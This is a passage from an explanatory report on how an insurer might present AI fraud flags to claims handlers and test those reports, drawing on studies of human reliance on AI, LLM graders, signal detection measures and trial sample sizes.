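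Confidence may be one reason why people stick to a recorded view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 27 participants sometimes gave a first answer that differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, after allowing for which of the two was correct. Confidence wasn't randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. Still, the result gives the insurer a reason to ask for something less final than a verdict. Before seeing the flag, the handler could record a rough chance of fraud and the check they would make next. If that estimate is far from the system's, the handler would then make the check.

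The order also matters within a report that contains a written narrative. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people a seller's description of a product, then an AI summary of customer reviews either before or after four actual reviews. According to the fitted model, a negative summary lowered opinions by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews and by 0.6 when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

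Participants were poor judges of what had swayed them. The summary changed their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful in only 16%. The researchers had rewritten real summaries to be entirely positive or negative, which exaggerates the effect, and they couldn't measure accuracy because opinions about a dog leash have no correct answer. Still, an insurer loses nothing by putting the invoice and the customer's account above the narrative. A screen showing only the evidence is a natural starting point for a handler who has not yet recorded a view.

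### Separate judgments combined by a rule

If people resist good advice after committing themselves and follow bad advice before, the insurer could stop giving advice altogether. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a *hybrid confirmation tree*, which works as follows:

1. A person and an AI system judge the case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that answer is final.

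The researchers applied this rule to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending. The tree beat AI advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall. The gain came from how each method settles a disagreement:

| Who was right at first | Final answer right with AI advice | Final answer right with a second person |
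|---|---|---|
| The AI | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person had no answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI twice as often. The tree did about 12 points worse across all cases where the AI was wrong, but the AI was right 77% of the time.

The extra accuracy takes extra labour, because the second person had to step in for anywhere from 22% of cases (book reviews) to 49% (spotting fake hotel reviews). The comparison somewhat favours the tree, since it sets up to two people against one person with advice, and some of the gain might come simply from having a second reader. The gain also depended on who that reader was. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, middling performers gained 9.7 points over AI advice when a strong performer broke the ties, and lost 3.3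 when a weak one did. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that job to senior staff.

Of these tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews is the closest to fraud detection. People working alone identified the fakes only 51% of the time, and a second opinion is of little use if neither person can do the task. The tree still did better than plain AI advice on the reviews, but worse than three versions of advice that came with explanations.

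An insurer also has to decide what counts as the AI's vote. Treating every flag as a vote for fraud seems natural, but 73% of those votes would be wrong. Suppose handlers who haven't seen the flag judge 80% of fraudulent claims and 80% of honest ones correctly, and make their mistakes independently. The month's 670 flagged claims would turn out like this:

| Rule | Frauds identified, of 180 | Honest customers judged fraudulent, of 490 | Second reviews |
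|---|---|---|---|
| One handler alone | 144 | 98 | 0 |
| Tree, with every flag a vote for fraud | 173 | 176 | 428 |
| Tree, with a vote for fraud only above a calibrated 50% | 134 | 23 | 212 |

Under the second rule, the flag already counts as one vote for fraud, so one suspicious handler is enough to accuse a customer. Under the third, the AI's vote counts as "fraud" only for the 70 claims in the 86% group and as "honest" for the rest, so most accusations need two people to agree.

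Each month, the third rule misses about 10 more frauds than one handler alone, at a cost of 1,500 each, and adds 212 reviews, at 40 each. The total extra cost is about 23,000 a month to spare 75 honest customers a wrongful refusal, or roughly 300 per customer. That is well worth paying if a wrongful refusal does harm worth 2,000, as in the earlier example.

Real results would be worse, because the same cases tend to be hard for both people and models. In the ten datasets, the second person rejected a wrong AI answer less than half the time. The handlers also need to work separately because, as Beck and colleagues point out, agreement between people who saw the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is.

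### A queue that gives the flag away

Hiding the flag achieves little if only flagged claims reach the fraud team, because the handler knows why the file is there and can start from 27% without seeing a score.

One remedy is to mix unflagged claims into the queue and tell handlers that some of the files are ordinary ones. Only about 0.2% of unflagged claims are fraudulent, so each one lowers the suspicion that comes with being in the queue:

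| Unflagged claims added to the 670 flagged ones | Chance that a claim in the queue is fraudulent | Extra cost at 40 a review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 0 |
| 168 (one for every four flags) | 22% | 6,700 |
| 670 (one for every flag) | 13% | 26,800 |

Even with one added claim for every flagged one, a claim in the queue is more than six times as likely to be fraudulent as an average claim. The added claims should resemble the flagged ones in type and size, or handlers will soon learn to recognise them. Nobody should contact the customers behind the added claims unless the handler finds a reason in the file. The insurer can also use the added claims as blind checks after launch.

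If someone already reads every claim to work out the payment, it may take less work to have that person record any doubts as part of their normal job, before the software releases the flag. They would judge the claim without the suspicion that comes with a referral, although they may know less about fraud than a specialist.

### The effort of disagreeing

A handler with a full queue has an incentive to accept flags if accepting takes one click but rejecting requires a written reason. If each reason takes four minutes to write, clearing the insurer's 490 honest customers would take 33 hours a month, while upholding every flag would take almost no time.

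In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, even the small effort of having to type in a corrected figure made workers reject fewer suggestions, both right and wrong. Overall accuracy did not fall. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect on accuracy or on how many suggestions workers corrected.

The insurer's wrong flags outnumber the right ones by almost three to one, so if the written reason led handlers to uphold an extra 5% of all flags, they would catch 9 more frauds but wrongly suspect about 25 more honest customers. Nobody has measured how many extra flags fraud handlers would uphold, and writing a reason is probably more of a burden than typing a number.

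Some public systems make agreement the easy option by design. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it, without first giving their own judgment. They reportedly disagree with it 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. Many of the assessments they confirm may be correct low-risk ratings, so we can't tell from the 3.2% how many mistakes officials let through.

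The simplest fix is to ask for the same amount of work whether the reviewer upholds or dismisses the flag, such as one sentence naming the evidence that decided the matter. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and a different group make the corrections. At the insurer, the handler would record only a decision, and a colleague would write it up. Requiring a written reason only for upholding a flag would protect honest customers but give busy handlers an incentive to dismiss flags on fraudulent claims.

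### Counting one suspicion twice

Some reports, like those at the Singapore bank OCBC, pair a classifier's flag with a narrative of warning signs that a language model wrote from the classifier's output. A handler who sees both could easily conclude that two systems examined the customer and each found something wrong.

The correct way to combine two signals is:

combined ratio = ratio of the flag × ratio of the narrative among claims already flagged

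If the language model writes a suspicious narrative whenever it receives a flag, it does so for honest and fraudulent claims alike. Among flagged claims, the narrative's ratio is therefore 1 and the probability stays at 27%. A handler who takes the narrative for a second flag, as reliable as the first and independent of it, multiplies 18 by 18:

| What the narrative adds | Combined ratio | Odds of fraud | Probability |
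|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it repeats the flag | 18 | 36 to 98 | 27% |
| Some separate evidence, with a ratio of 3 | 54 | 108 to 98 | 52% |
| A second independent flag, as the handler assumes | 324 | 648 to 98 | 87% |

On that reasoning, the handler would expect 582 frauds among the month's 670 flags, when there are only 180.

The middle row is achievable. The insurer could give the language model the claim file without the classifier's output and count how often it finds flagged claims suspicious. If it found 60% of the frauds and 20% of the honest claims suspicious, the ratio would be 3. As with the late invoice date, the count has to use only flagged claims, or the same evidence could count twice.

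### When a language model trusts another tool

A language model that receives another tool's findings may accept them without checking, much as a person might. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested models that looked for security flaws in code with the help of notes from an analysis program. Some of the notes gave either a *false assurance* that a missing safety check was present or a *false alarm* that an existing check was missing. The study covered 16,572 audits by eleven model set-ups from four companies.

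False assurances reduced the share of flaws found by as much as 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms did not clearly reduce any model's accuracy. One DeepSeek model even cleared more of the repaired code after a false alarm, 79% instead of 67%, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

The models seem to have been able to spot the false assurances but often didn't check for them. During its audits, the same DeepSeek model openly disputed a false alarm in 80% of its answers and a false assurance in only 28%. When the researchers asked it to check each note separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

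The models checked alarms about code carefully, and they could refute a false one by finding the safety check on the page. An insurer's language model may have more trouble refuting a false fraud flag, because a claim file may contain nothing that proves the customer honest. The model could look, find nothing and repeat the suspicion. The results on assurances probably apply better to insurance claims. If another tool wrongly reports "invoice verified", the language model may stop examining the invoice and miss a forgery.

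Liu and Gao also tried several remedies. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note didn't help, even when the line contradicted the note. Telling the model to treat assurances as unverified raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in the first test, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, and the second gain could be due to chance. Having the model reach a verdict before it saw the notes gave little protection against false assurances.

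The most successful method was a separate step in which the model checked every note against the code and passed on a list of those the code contradicted. On unseen code with false assurances, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, though that gain is less certain. For the insurer, this would mean checking "invoice verified" against the plumber's record before the language model starts on the narrative.

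### Recording where each signal came from

To avoid counting a suspicion twice, the handler or the software has to know which signals depend on one another. For each signal, the report should record which system and version produced it, when, what material that system had read, whether it had seen another system's output, and whether anyone has checked the result against the source. For the water-damage claim, the main entries might be:

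| Signal | Source | What the source had seen | Effect on the 27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Fraud classifier | Claim form, policy history and invoice details | Already included |
| "The invoice appears suspicious" | Language model | The claim file and the flag | None, unless the insurer has measured what it adds |
| File creation date of 6 March | The invoice's stored details | The invoice file | None, if the classifier used the date |
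| No record of the job | The plumber, by phone | The plumber's own records | New evidence |

The handler doesn't need to read the whole record for every claim. Since the models in the code study ignored a contradiction printed next to the note, a busy person may well ignore a column headed "source". The software can use the record to group signals that share an origin and show one probability for the group. It can also put a sentence above the narrative: "This summary is based on the fraud model's flag and is not a second opinion."

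## Testing a report before it is used

The insurer can test a new report in two stages before it affects any customer. It can first generate reports on claim files whose facts it already knows and check the text for errors, then give reports to handlers and count their wrong decisions. Checking the text is quick, but an error-free report can still lead handlers to accuse more honest customers. Testing handlers takes much longer, and overall accuracy, the obvious measure, can hide a rise in these false accusations.

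The insurer will probably have to test the reports itself. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveys 18 publications on language models in fraud detection and investigation. None reported whether the models' probabilities were calibrated, and only three included evidence from reviewers or other users.

### Files that differ in one fact

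The insurer can test whether the model responds to the evidence by giving it two files that are identical except for one fact that matters, and comparing the reports. A single report isn't enough, because the model might write much the same about every claim.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, built 11,478 such pairs from Chinese criminal cases. In one file of each pair, the facts establish the charge. In the other, a single change means that they don't. The researchers count errors in both directions:

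false-guilty rate = guilty verdicts on files that do not establish the charge / all such files

false-not-guilty rate = not-guilty verdicts on files that do establish the charge / all such files

A low false-guilty rate means little unless we also know what share of genuinely suspicious files the model flags. Suppose the insurer rewrites its prompt, and the share of clean files flagged as suspicious falls from 30% to 15%. If the share of genuinely suspicious files flagged also falls, from 90% to 78%, the model is flagging fewer files of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart.

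Models may lean toward guilt because of their training data. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) points out that verdict-prediction models usually train on prosecutors' statements of the facts, even in cases that ended in acquittal. A claim file that opens with a fraud flag could bias a report in a similar way.

For the water-damage claim, the insurer could start with the original file, in which the invoice has a creation date of 6 March, and make these versions:

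| Change to the file | What a good report does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives the dates and a possible innocent explanation |
| The creation date is 27 February | Raises no suspicion about the date |
| The plumber's email of 6 March says "here is another copy" | Cites the email beside the late date |
| Only the flag remains, with no documents | States that the file contains no evidence of fraud |
| Half the routine paperwork is missing | Still gives the late date |
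| The customer has a different name | Matches the report on the original file |

If every short file in the test were innocent, a model could score well by treating short files as innocent. Wang and colleagues therefore included the version with missing paperwork, in which the shortened files still contained enough evidence to establish the charge.

Changing the name tests for prejudice. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) uses this method on court cases. It changes a fact that should make no difference and submits each version separately so that the model can't compare them.

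### Files with nothing to find

Most flagged customers are honest, so the insurer also needs to know how the model writes about a file with nothing wrong in it. *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which three language models wrote reports on evidence from two phones. The researchers had decided in advance that the evidence from one phone supported no reportable findings. The prompt told the models to use only the supplied evidence and to say when it was insufficient.

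The models still made 65 statements about that phone. The researchers set aside 17 that had no factual content. Of the other 48, the evidence did not support 38 and contradicted one. The models tended to present technical records as findings, although the presence of a file doesn't show who used the phone or what they intended.

On the other phone, all three models found all 27 facts that the researchers wanted in the report, but their citations of the evidence were much less reliable. One model gave 168 of the 189 valid citations needed, another gave 145 of 189, and the third gave none of 135. A handler could therefore not have used the third model's citations to check any of the facts it reported.

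Each model wrote only one report per phone, and the model with no valid citations was a small one from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to what a current model would do. The experiment does show why a test set needs empty files, because the results would have looked far better with only the other phone.

### Scoring the reports

Das and colleagues split each report into separate factual statements and labelled each one as supported, unsupported, contradicted, or overstated. The insurer can do the same, but it should score accusations per report:

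unsupported accusation rate = reports with at least one accusation that the file does not support / all reports

omitted alternative rate = reports that leave out an innocent explanation found in the file / all reports on files that contain one

Suppose a report contains 30 accurate statements and one unsupported claim that the customer forged the invoice. That claim is only 3% of the report's statements, but it could decide the case.

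Labeling the statements also takes judgment. In the phone study, the original labels and an independent recheck agreed on 494 of 612 statements (81%). The researchers settled the rest without seeing the competing labels or the reasons for them, which was sensible because the insurer's own staff wrote the prompt.

A clean result on a small test isn't very reassuring. If 300 reports on honest claims contain no unsupported accusations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of reports. At that rate, the insurer's 490 false flags a month would lead to unsupported accusations against about five customers.

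To test the probability stated in a report, the insurer needs claims that it has already resolved, in their real proportions, and the same calibration checks that it runs on its classifier. Invented claims can't be used for this test because they have no real outcomes.

### Using an AI model as the grader

Reading thousands of reports takes people a long time, so developers often have another model grade them against written rules. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the document. Each prompt comes with a *rubric*, a short note on what counts as compliance in that situation. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

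GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take these percentages too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are also mostly simple, everyday requests. So an insurer can't conclude from a score of 87% that a model will write fair reports 87% of the time.

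Their way of checking the rubrics is worth copying. For each prompt, they wrote hypothetical answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and tested whether the grader gave the same labels using the rubric. The insurer could write one good and one bad report for each of its own rules, such as "Do not state what the customer intended", and check that the grader can tell them apart.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is an outside audit of 16 models. A language model wrote most of the test, 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and other models graded the answers. Measured against their own developers' rules, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 64%. GPT-4.1's score is given as 74% in the paper's main results but 79% in its introduction. All are old models, and the researchers chose prompts to produce a mix of good and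 bad answers, so the scores partly reflect how hard they made the test.

In one of their examples, graders followed a rule too literally. OpenAI's rules required models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice and admit a lack of expertise. The graders failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save a life. A grader with the rule "Always include an innocent explanation" might similarly pass a report that offers an absurd one.

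Rules can also lose their exceptions when they are extracted for a test. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, used models to extract 1,003 rules from eleven policy documents. The rules were usually faithful to the documents, but some lost their qualifiers, which made compliant answers look like violations. For example, "Do not state intent unless the customer has admitted it" could become "Do not state intent".

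A report's score also depends on the grader. When Rhodes and Singer regraded stored answers with models from two other companies, one model's score varied by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three graders judged the same 5,000 answers against OpenAI's rules. One found problems in 48% of them, and the other two in about 36%. An insurer can therefore compare two versions of a report by using the same grader for both, but it shouldn't set a pass mark of, say, 90%.

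Agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are right. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that rewriting rubrics for clarity increased agreement among AI graders but not their agreement with people. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that taking a majority vote helps, but with diminishing returns.

AI graders do best on concrete questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which graded software designs against specific criteria, a single AI judgment matched a human reviewer's 89.9% of the time, about as often as two human reviewers matched each other (89.6%). *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that AI graders came close to human agreement levels on an objective rubric but fell well short on two subjective ones. The insurer could let a model check whether a report gives both dates and have people judge whether its tone is fair.

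Even then, the insurer has to check the grader on reports written by a model. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of reasoning about German law, an AI grader could adequately replace an expert in grading answers written by people, but not answers written by language models.

A test of the grader should include good reports as well as bad ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed recommendations, half of which contained an error. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks behind them. The models caught almost every error with or without this account, but some rejected more of the correct recommendations when they had it. The worst affected model rejected 58% of correct recommendations without an account and 96% with the most detailed one. Two models that were more advanced barely changed. An insurer that tested its grader only on faulty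 reports would have missed these wrongful rejections.

### Setting up a trial with handlers

A report that passes the text test is ready for handlers, but not yet for live claims. A trial needs at least these five groups, or *arms*:

| Arm | What the handler sees | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone | The claim file, with no sign of a flag | Mistakes that handlers make without the system |
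| AI alone | No handler takes part, and the software applies a fixed rule | Whether handlers improve on the software |
| Flag | The file and the flag | The effect of the flag itself |
| Flag with score | The file, the flag and a calibrated probability | What the score adds |
| Evidence-only display | The file and selected material, with no flag, verdict or score | Whether organising the evidence helps |

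The insurer should assign handlers to the trial arms at random and use the same pool of claims in each. The evidence-only display must also appear on unflagged claims, or handlers will soon treat it as a flag.

The participants should be people who review claims for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice, 20 of which used participants without relevant expertise. Online workers can help the insurer find confusing wording, but their error rates may differ considerably from those of its claims handlers.

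The test should also use a realistic mix of fraudulent and legitimate claims, since the retail fraud analysts seemed to do worse with a score when the fraud rate was artificial and better when it was real. Among the insurer's flagged claims, 27% are fraudulent, so a handler who reviews 20 wrong flags should also see about seven right ones.

Missed frauds are harder to include in realistic numbers. Only about one unflagged claim in 470 is fraudulent, so a handler could work through a whole trial without seeing one. The insurer has to add a few, mix them with ordinary unflagged claims, and report the results separately so they don't distort the overall figures.

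To score the decisions, the insurer must know whether each claim in the trial was fraudulent. It can use flagged claims that solid evidence later cleared, and unflagged ones that a tip-off, for example, later revealed to be fraudulent. But these are probably easier to judge than typical claims, because somebody eventually worked them out. A trial that leaves out unresolved cases may therefore underestimate how often handlers make mistakes.

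### Measuring mistakes and reliance

Two error rates come directly from the definitions of commission and omission errors:

commission error rate = wrong flags that reviewers upheld / all wrong flags they reviewed

omission error rate = unflagged frauds that reviewers cleared / all unflagged frauds they reviewed

The insurer should compare both with the reviewer-alone arm. If handlers wrongly accuse 20% of these honest customers without a flag and 40% with one, the flag causes about half the mistakes in the flagged cases. A third figure, the share of correct flags that reviewers dismiss, shows whether a format that protects honest customers also lets more fraud through.

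Researchers can measure the system's influence more directly if they know what the reviewer thought before seeing its output. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, describe two measures that Schemmer and colleagues developed:

relative AI reliance = times the reviewer switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / times the reviewer was wrong at first and the AI was right

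relative self-reliance = times the reviewer kept a right answer against the AI's wrong one / times the reviewer was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both measures equal 1 for a reviewer who always takes good advice and always resists bad advice. They leave out cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the advice influenced the reviewer.

Suppose handlers judge 700 wrongly flagged claims, first without the flag and then with it. Without the flag, they correctly clear 560. After seeing it, they keep 420 of those decisions and reverse 140, so their relative self-reliance is 420 / 560 = 0.75. They had already misjudged the other 140 claims, and the flag confirms those decisions. In total, they uphold 280 of the 700 wrong flags, a commission error rate of 40%.

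The 140 reversals are the easiest errors for a better report to prevent. Preventing half of them would lower the commission error rate to 30% and raise relative self-reliance to 0.875.

A score of 1 on both measures may be impossible. If nothing in the file distinguishes an honest claim from a fraudulent one, even a perfect reasoner will get some wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. This shows separately how much people lose by following the AI too much or too little, and how much they lose by failing to tell good advice from bad.

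Recording a first judgment also makes handlers less open to the flag. If handlers will see the flag first in their real work, a trial that asks for their judgment first tests a different procedure. The insurer can still compare commission errors between arms, or have handlers judge the same files without the flag several weeks before they see them with it.

### Equal accuracy, different accusations

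The signal detection theory that Howard and colleagues applied to face matching also works for fraud review. It needs only two numbers, the share of frauds that handlers uphold (the hit rate, H) and the share of honest claims that they uphold (the false-alarm rate, F):

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means handlers distinguish the two kinds of claim better, and a lower c means they accuse on less evidence.

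The formulas don't work if a handler upholds all or none of the claims of one kind, because z is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of claims upheld and 1 to the total. A handler who upheld none of 20 wrong flags would get a false-alarm rate of 0.5 / 21, or 2.4%.

Suppose the insurer tries two formats on a month's 670 flagged claims:

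| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds upheld, of 180 | 133 | 74 |
| Honest customers wrongly accused, of 490 | 73 | 14 |
| Correct decisions, of 670 | 550 (82%) | 550 (82%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Response bias, c | 0.20 | 1.06 |

Handlers are equally accurate with either format, and equally good at telling fraudulent claims from legitimate ones. But format A leads to 59 more wrongful accusations and 59 fewer missed frauds a month than the other format, a difference that would not show up in a trial that reported only accuracy.

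The insurer can choose between the formats by comparing the cost of their mistakes. If every accusation ends in a refusal, each wrongful refusal does harm worth 2,000, and each missed fraud costs 1,500, then mistakes cost 216,500 a month under format A and 187,000 under format B. If the insurer valued the harm to an honest customer at only 1,000, format A would be cheaper.

In the AI-alone arm, a rule that accused only the 70 customers in the model's 86% group would be right about 540 claims, and its mistakes would cost 200,000. Handlers' mistakes cost more than that with format A and somewhat less with format B, before counting the cost of the handlers' time.

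The best response bias is not 0, as the word "bias" might suggest. It depends on the base rate and the costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula that, for these flagged claims, becomes:

evidence needed = (490 / 180) × (2,000 / 1,500) ≈ 3.6

A handler should refuse a flagged claim only if the other evidence is at least 3.6 times as probable for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one. For handlers with a d′ of 1.68, that threshold is a c of about 0.77 (the natural logarithm of 3.6, divided by d′). Format A makes handlers much too ready to accuse, and format B makes them slightly too reluctant.

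*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found this kind of difference in an experiment with 290 people. Participants decided whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, despite misleading clues. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from a simulated system that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

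The groups did not differ clearly in accuracy or sensitivity, but they did differ in how much evidence they wanted:

| Compared with no AI | Change in c |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration tools | −0.21 |
| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (could be due to chance) |

The baseline threshold (c) in Benk and Miller's model was 1.16. For someone with a sensitivity (d′) of 1, a fall of 0.34 from that level would raise the false-alarm rate from about 5% to 9%, which in fraud review would nearly double the number of honest people accused. The groups that saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, lowered their thresholds further between the practice puzzles and the test. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation didn't, but they took 49 seconds per puzzle, compared with 29 for those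 who saw only a recommendation.

The experiment shows that recommendations can change the balance of errors without changing accuracy, but whether that is harmful depends on the task. The unaided threshold, a c of 1.16, was very cautious and may not have been the right one, although Benk and Miller suggest it was by calling the shift a hidden bias. If missing a theme had serious consequences, a lower threshold would have been an improvement.

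The evidence on expertise is weaker. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their threshold was no different, and Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible. But all the participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, ten for practice and ten in the test. Claims handlers may react differently to a fraud flag, so the insurer has to measure their response bias too.

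### Why trust ratings and agreement rates are not enough

Neither handlers' stated trust in the report nor how often they agree with it shows whether they follow it at the right times, though both are much easier to measure.

If a handler upholds 180 of the 670 flags, the agreement rate is 27%. The rate is the same whether the handler picked out exactly the 180 frauds or chose at random, upholding about 48 frauds and accusing 132 honest customers. The rate at which people change their minds after seeing the flag has the same weakness, because it combines corrected mistakes with new ones.

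Ratings are even less direct. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their ratings explained only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. The comparison also didn't separate good advice from bad. A handler who trusts the system may have good reason to, or may have stopped checking its reports.

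Even a measure of correct decisions can mislead if it combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the share of cases in which people used the advice correctly by 2 to 4 percentage points. This gain came mostly from people agreeing with the AI more often, not from better judgment, because the explanations had about the same effect on agreement whether the AI was right or wrong. More agreement raises the score whenever the AI is right more often than it is wrong. The same change would do more harm than good at the insurer, where only 27% of the flags are right.

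The insurer should therefore report results for right and wrong flags separately. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether handlers understand a report and are willing to use it.

### How many decisions the trial needs

Suppose handlers uphold 40% of wrong flags with the current report, and the insurer would adopt a new report if it cut this to 30%. With 490 wrong flags a month, 49 fewer honest customers would have a wrong flag upheld each month. The insurer wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, and the usual 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none.

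The number of wrong-flag decisions needed in each arm is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.30 and p is their average, 0.35. 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. This gives (1.322 + 0.564)² / 0.01, or about 356 decisions per arm. Correct flags don't count toward this number, because reviewers can't make a commission error on them.

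The formula assumes that every decision is independent, as if 356 handlers each judged one claim. In practice each handler judges several, and some handlers are more suspicious than others, so their decisions are correlated. If each handler judges m wrong flags and the correlation between their decisions is r, the insurer has to multiply the total by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

With 20 wrong flags per handler and a correlation of 0.05, clustering multiplies the required sample size by 1.95. The trial then needs about 694 decisions, or 35 handlers, per arm. Doubling the wrong flags per handler to 40 reduces the requirement only from 35 handlers to 27. If the correlation were 0.15, the insurer would need 69 handlers per arm with 20 wrong flags each, so it should estimate the correlation in a small pilot first.

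Researchers often base sample sizes on a default effect size instead. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) used the default "medium" effect in a standard program, which called for 230 participants across four groups. But a default effect size is unrelated to how many wrongful accusations an insurer will accept. A smaller improvement could still be worth having, although detecting a fall from 40% to 35% would take about 144 handlers per arm.

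Reviewing the invented insurer's flags is roughly one full-time job, so it doesn't have the 70 fraud handlers needed to compare two formats. It could use fewer if each handler tried both formats, in random order and with different claims for each. A handler who is quick to suspect fraud would then affect the results for both formats about equally. If the new format helps most handlers to a similar extent, about 18 could be enough, each judging 20 wrong flags in each format.

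With the correct flags included, each of the 18 handlers would review 54 flagged claims, which would take about two days. At 40 a review, this trial would cost about 39,000, compared with 76,000 for a trial with 70 handlers who each use one format. If upholding a wrong flag leads to a refusal that does 2,000 worth of harm, preventing 49 of these refusals a month would be worth 98,000, which is more than even the larger trial would cost. The insurer would still have to borrow handlers from other companies or ask the software's vendor to organise the trial.

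The handlers also need to judge a wide range of claims. If everyone judged the same 20 wrong flags, one unusually misleading file could determine the result, no matter how many people took part.

If each handler in a trial of this size saw only one or two missed frauds, the insurer would notice a very large rise in omission errors but not a moderate one. Before the trial starts, the insurer should decide which result would count as success, including how many extra missed frauds it would accept in return for fewer wrongful accusations. Otherwise, with several arms and several measures, it will probably find some comparison that favours the format it already liked.

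## Checking reviewers' decisions in live use

A trial uses claims that the insurer already knows to be honest or fraudulent. After launch, the insurer has little evidence except its handlers' decisions, and a handler who upholds a wrong flag records an honest customer as a fraudster. If the insurer judges the model by those records, the model seems more accurate the more often handlers defer to it. The insurer therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from those decisions, such as second reviews by people who haven't seen the flag. When Michigan reviewed its unemployment fraud findings, it reversed 44% of those that had gone to an investigator.

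### What the insurer's records show

Suppose that in one month handlers uphold 162 of the 180 true flags and 147 of the 490 false ones. That is 309 of 670, or 46%. Nobody at the insurer knows which of the 309 are wrong, so its records differ from the truth:

| | Insurer's records | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 309 of 670 (46%) | 180 of 670 (27%) |
| Share of all fraud that the model flags | 100% | 90% |
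| Share of all claims that are fraudulent | 3.1% | 2% |

The model's precision is 46% according to the records but really 27%, and almost half the customers recorded as fraudsters are honest. The model also appears to catch every fraud, because no handler looked for fraud among the unflagged claims.

Now suppose the handlers get busier and start upholding all the true flags and half the false ones. The recorded precision rises to 63% although the model hasn't changed, and the number of honest customers wrongly accused rises from 147 to 245. A manager who watched only the agreement rate would think the system had improved. High agreement can also mean that the model is very good, but the manager can't tell which is true from the rate alone.

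The insurer can correct the total if it knows how often handlers uphold true flags (H) and false flags (F). The recorded share is H × true share + F × (1 − true share), which gives:

true share = (recorded share − F) / (H − F)

Here H is 0.90 and F is 0.30, so the true share is (0.461 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 27%. To estimate H and F, the insurer needs a sample of claims for which someone has established the truth another way. Even then, the insurer can't use the formula to identify the 147 honest customers.

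### Retraining on handlers' decisions

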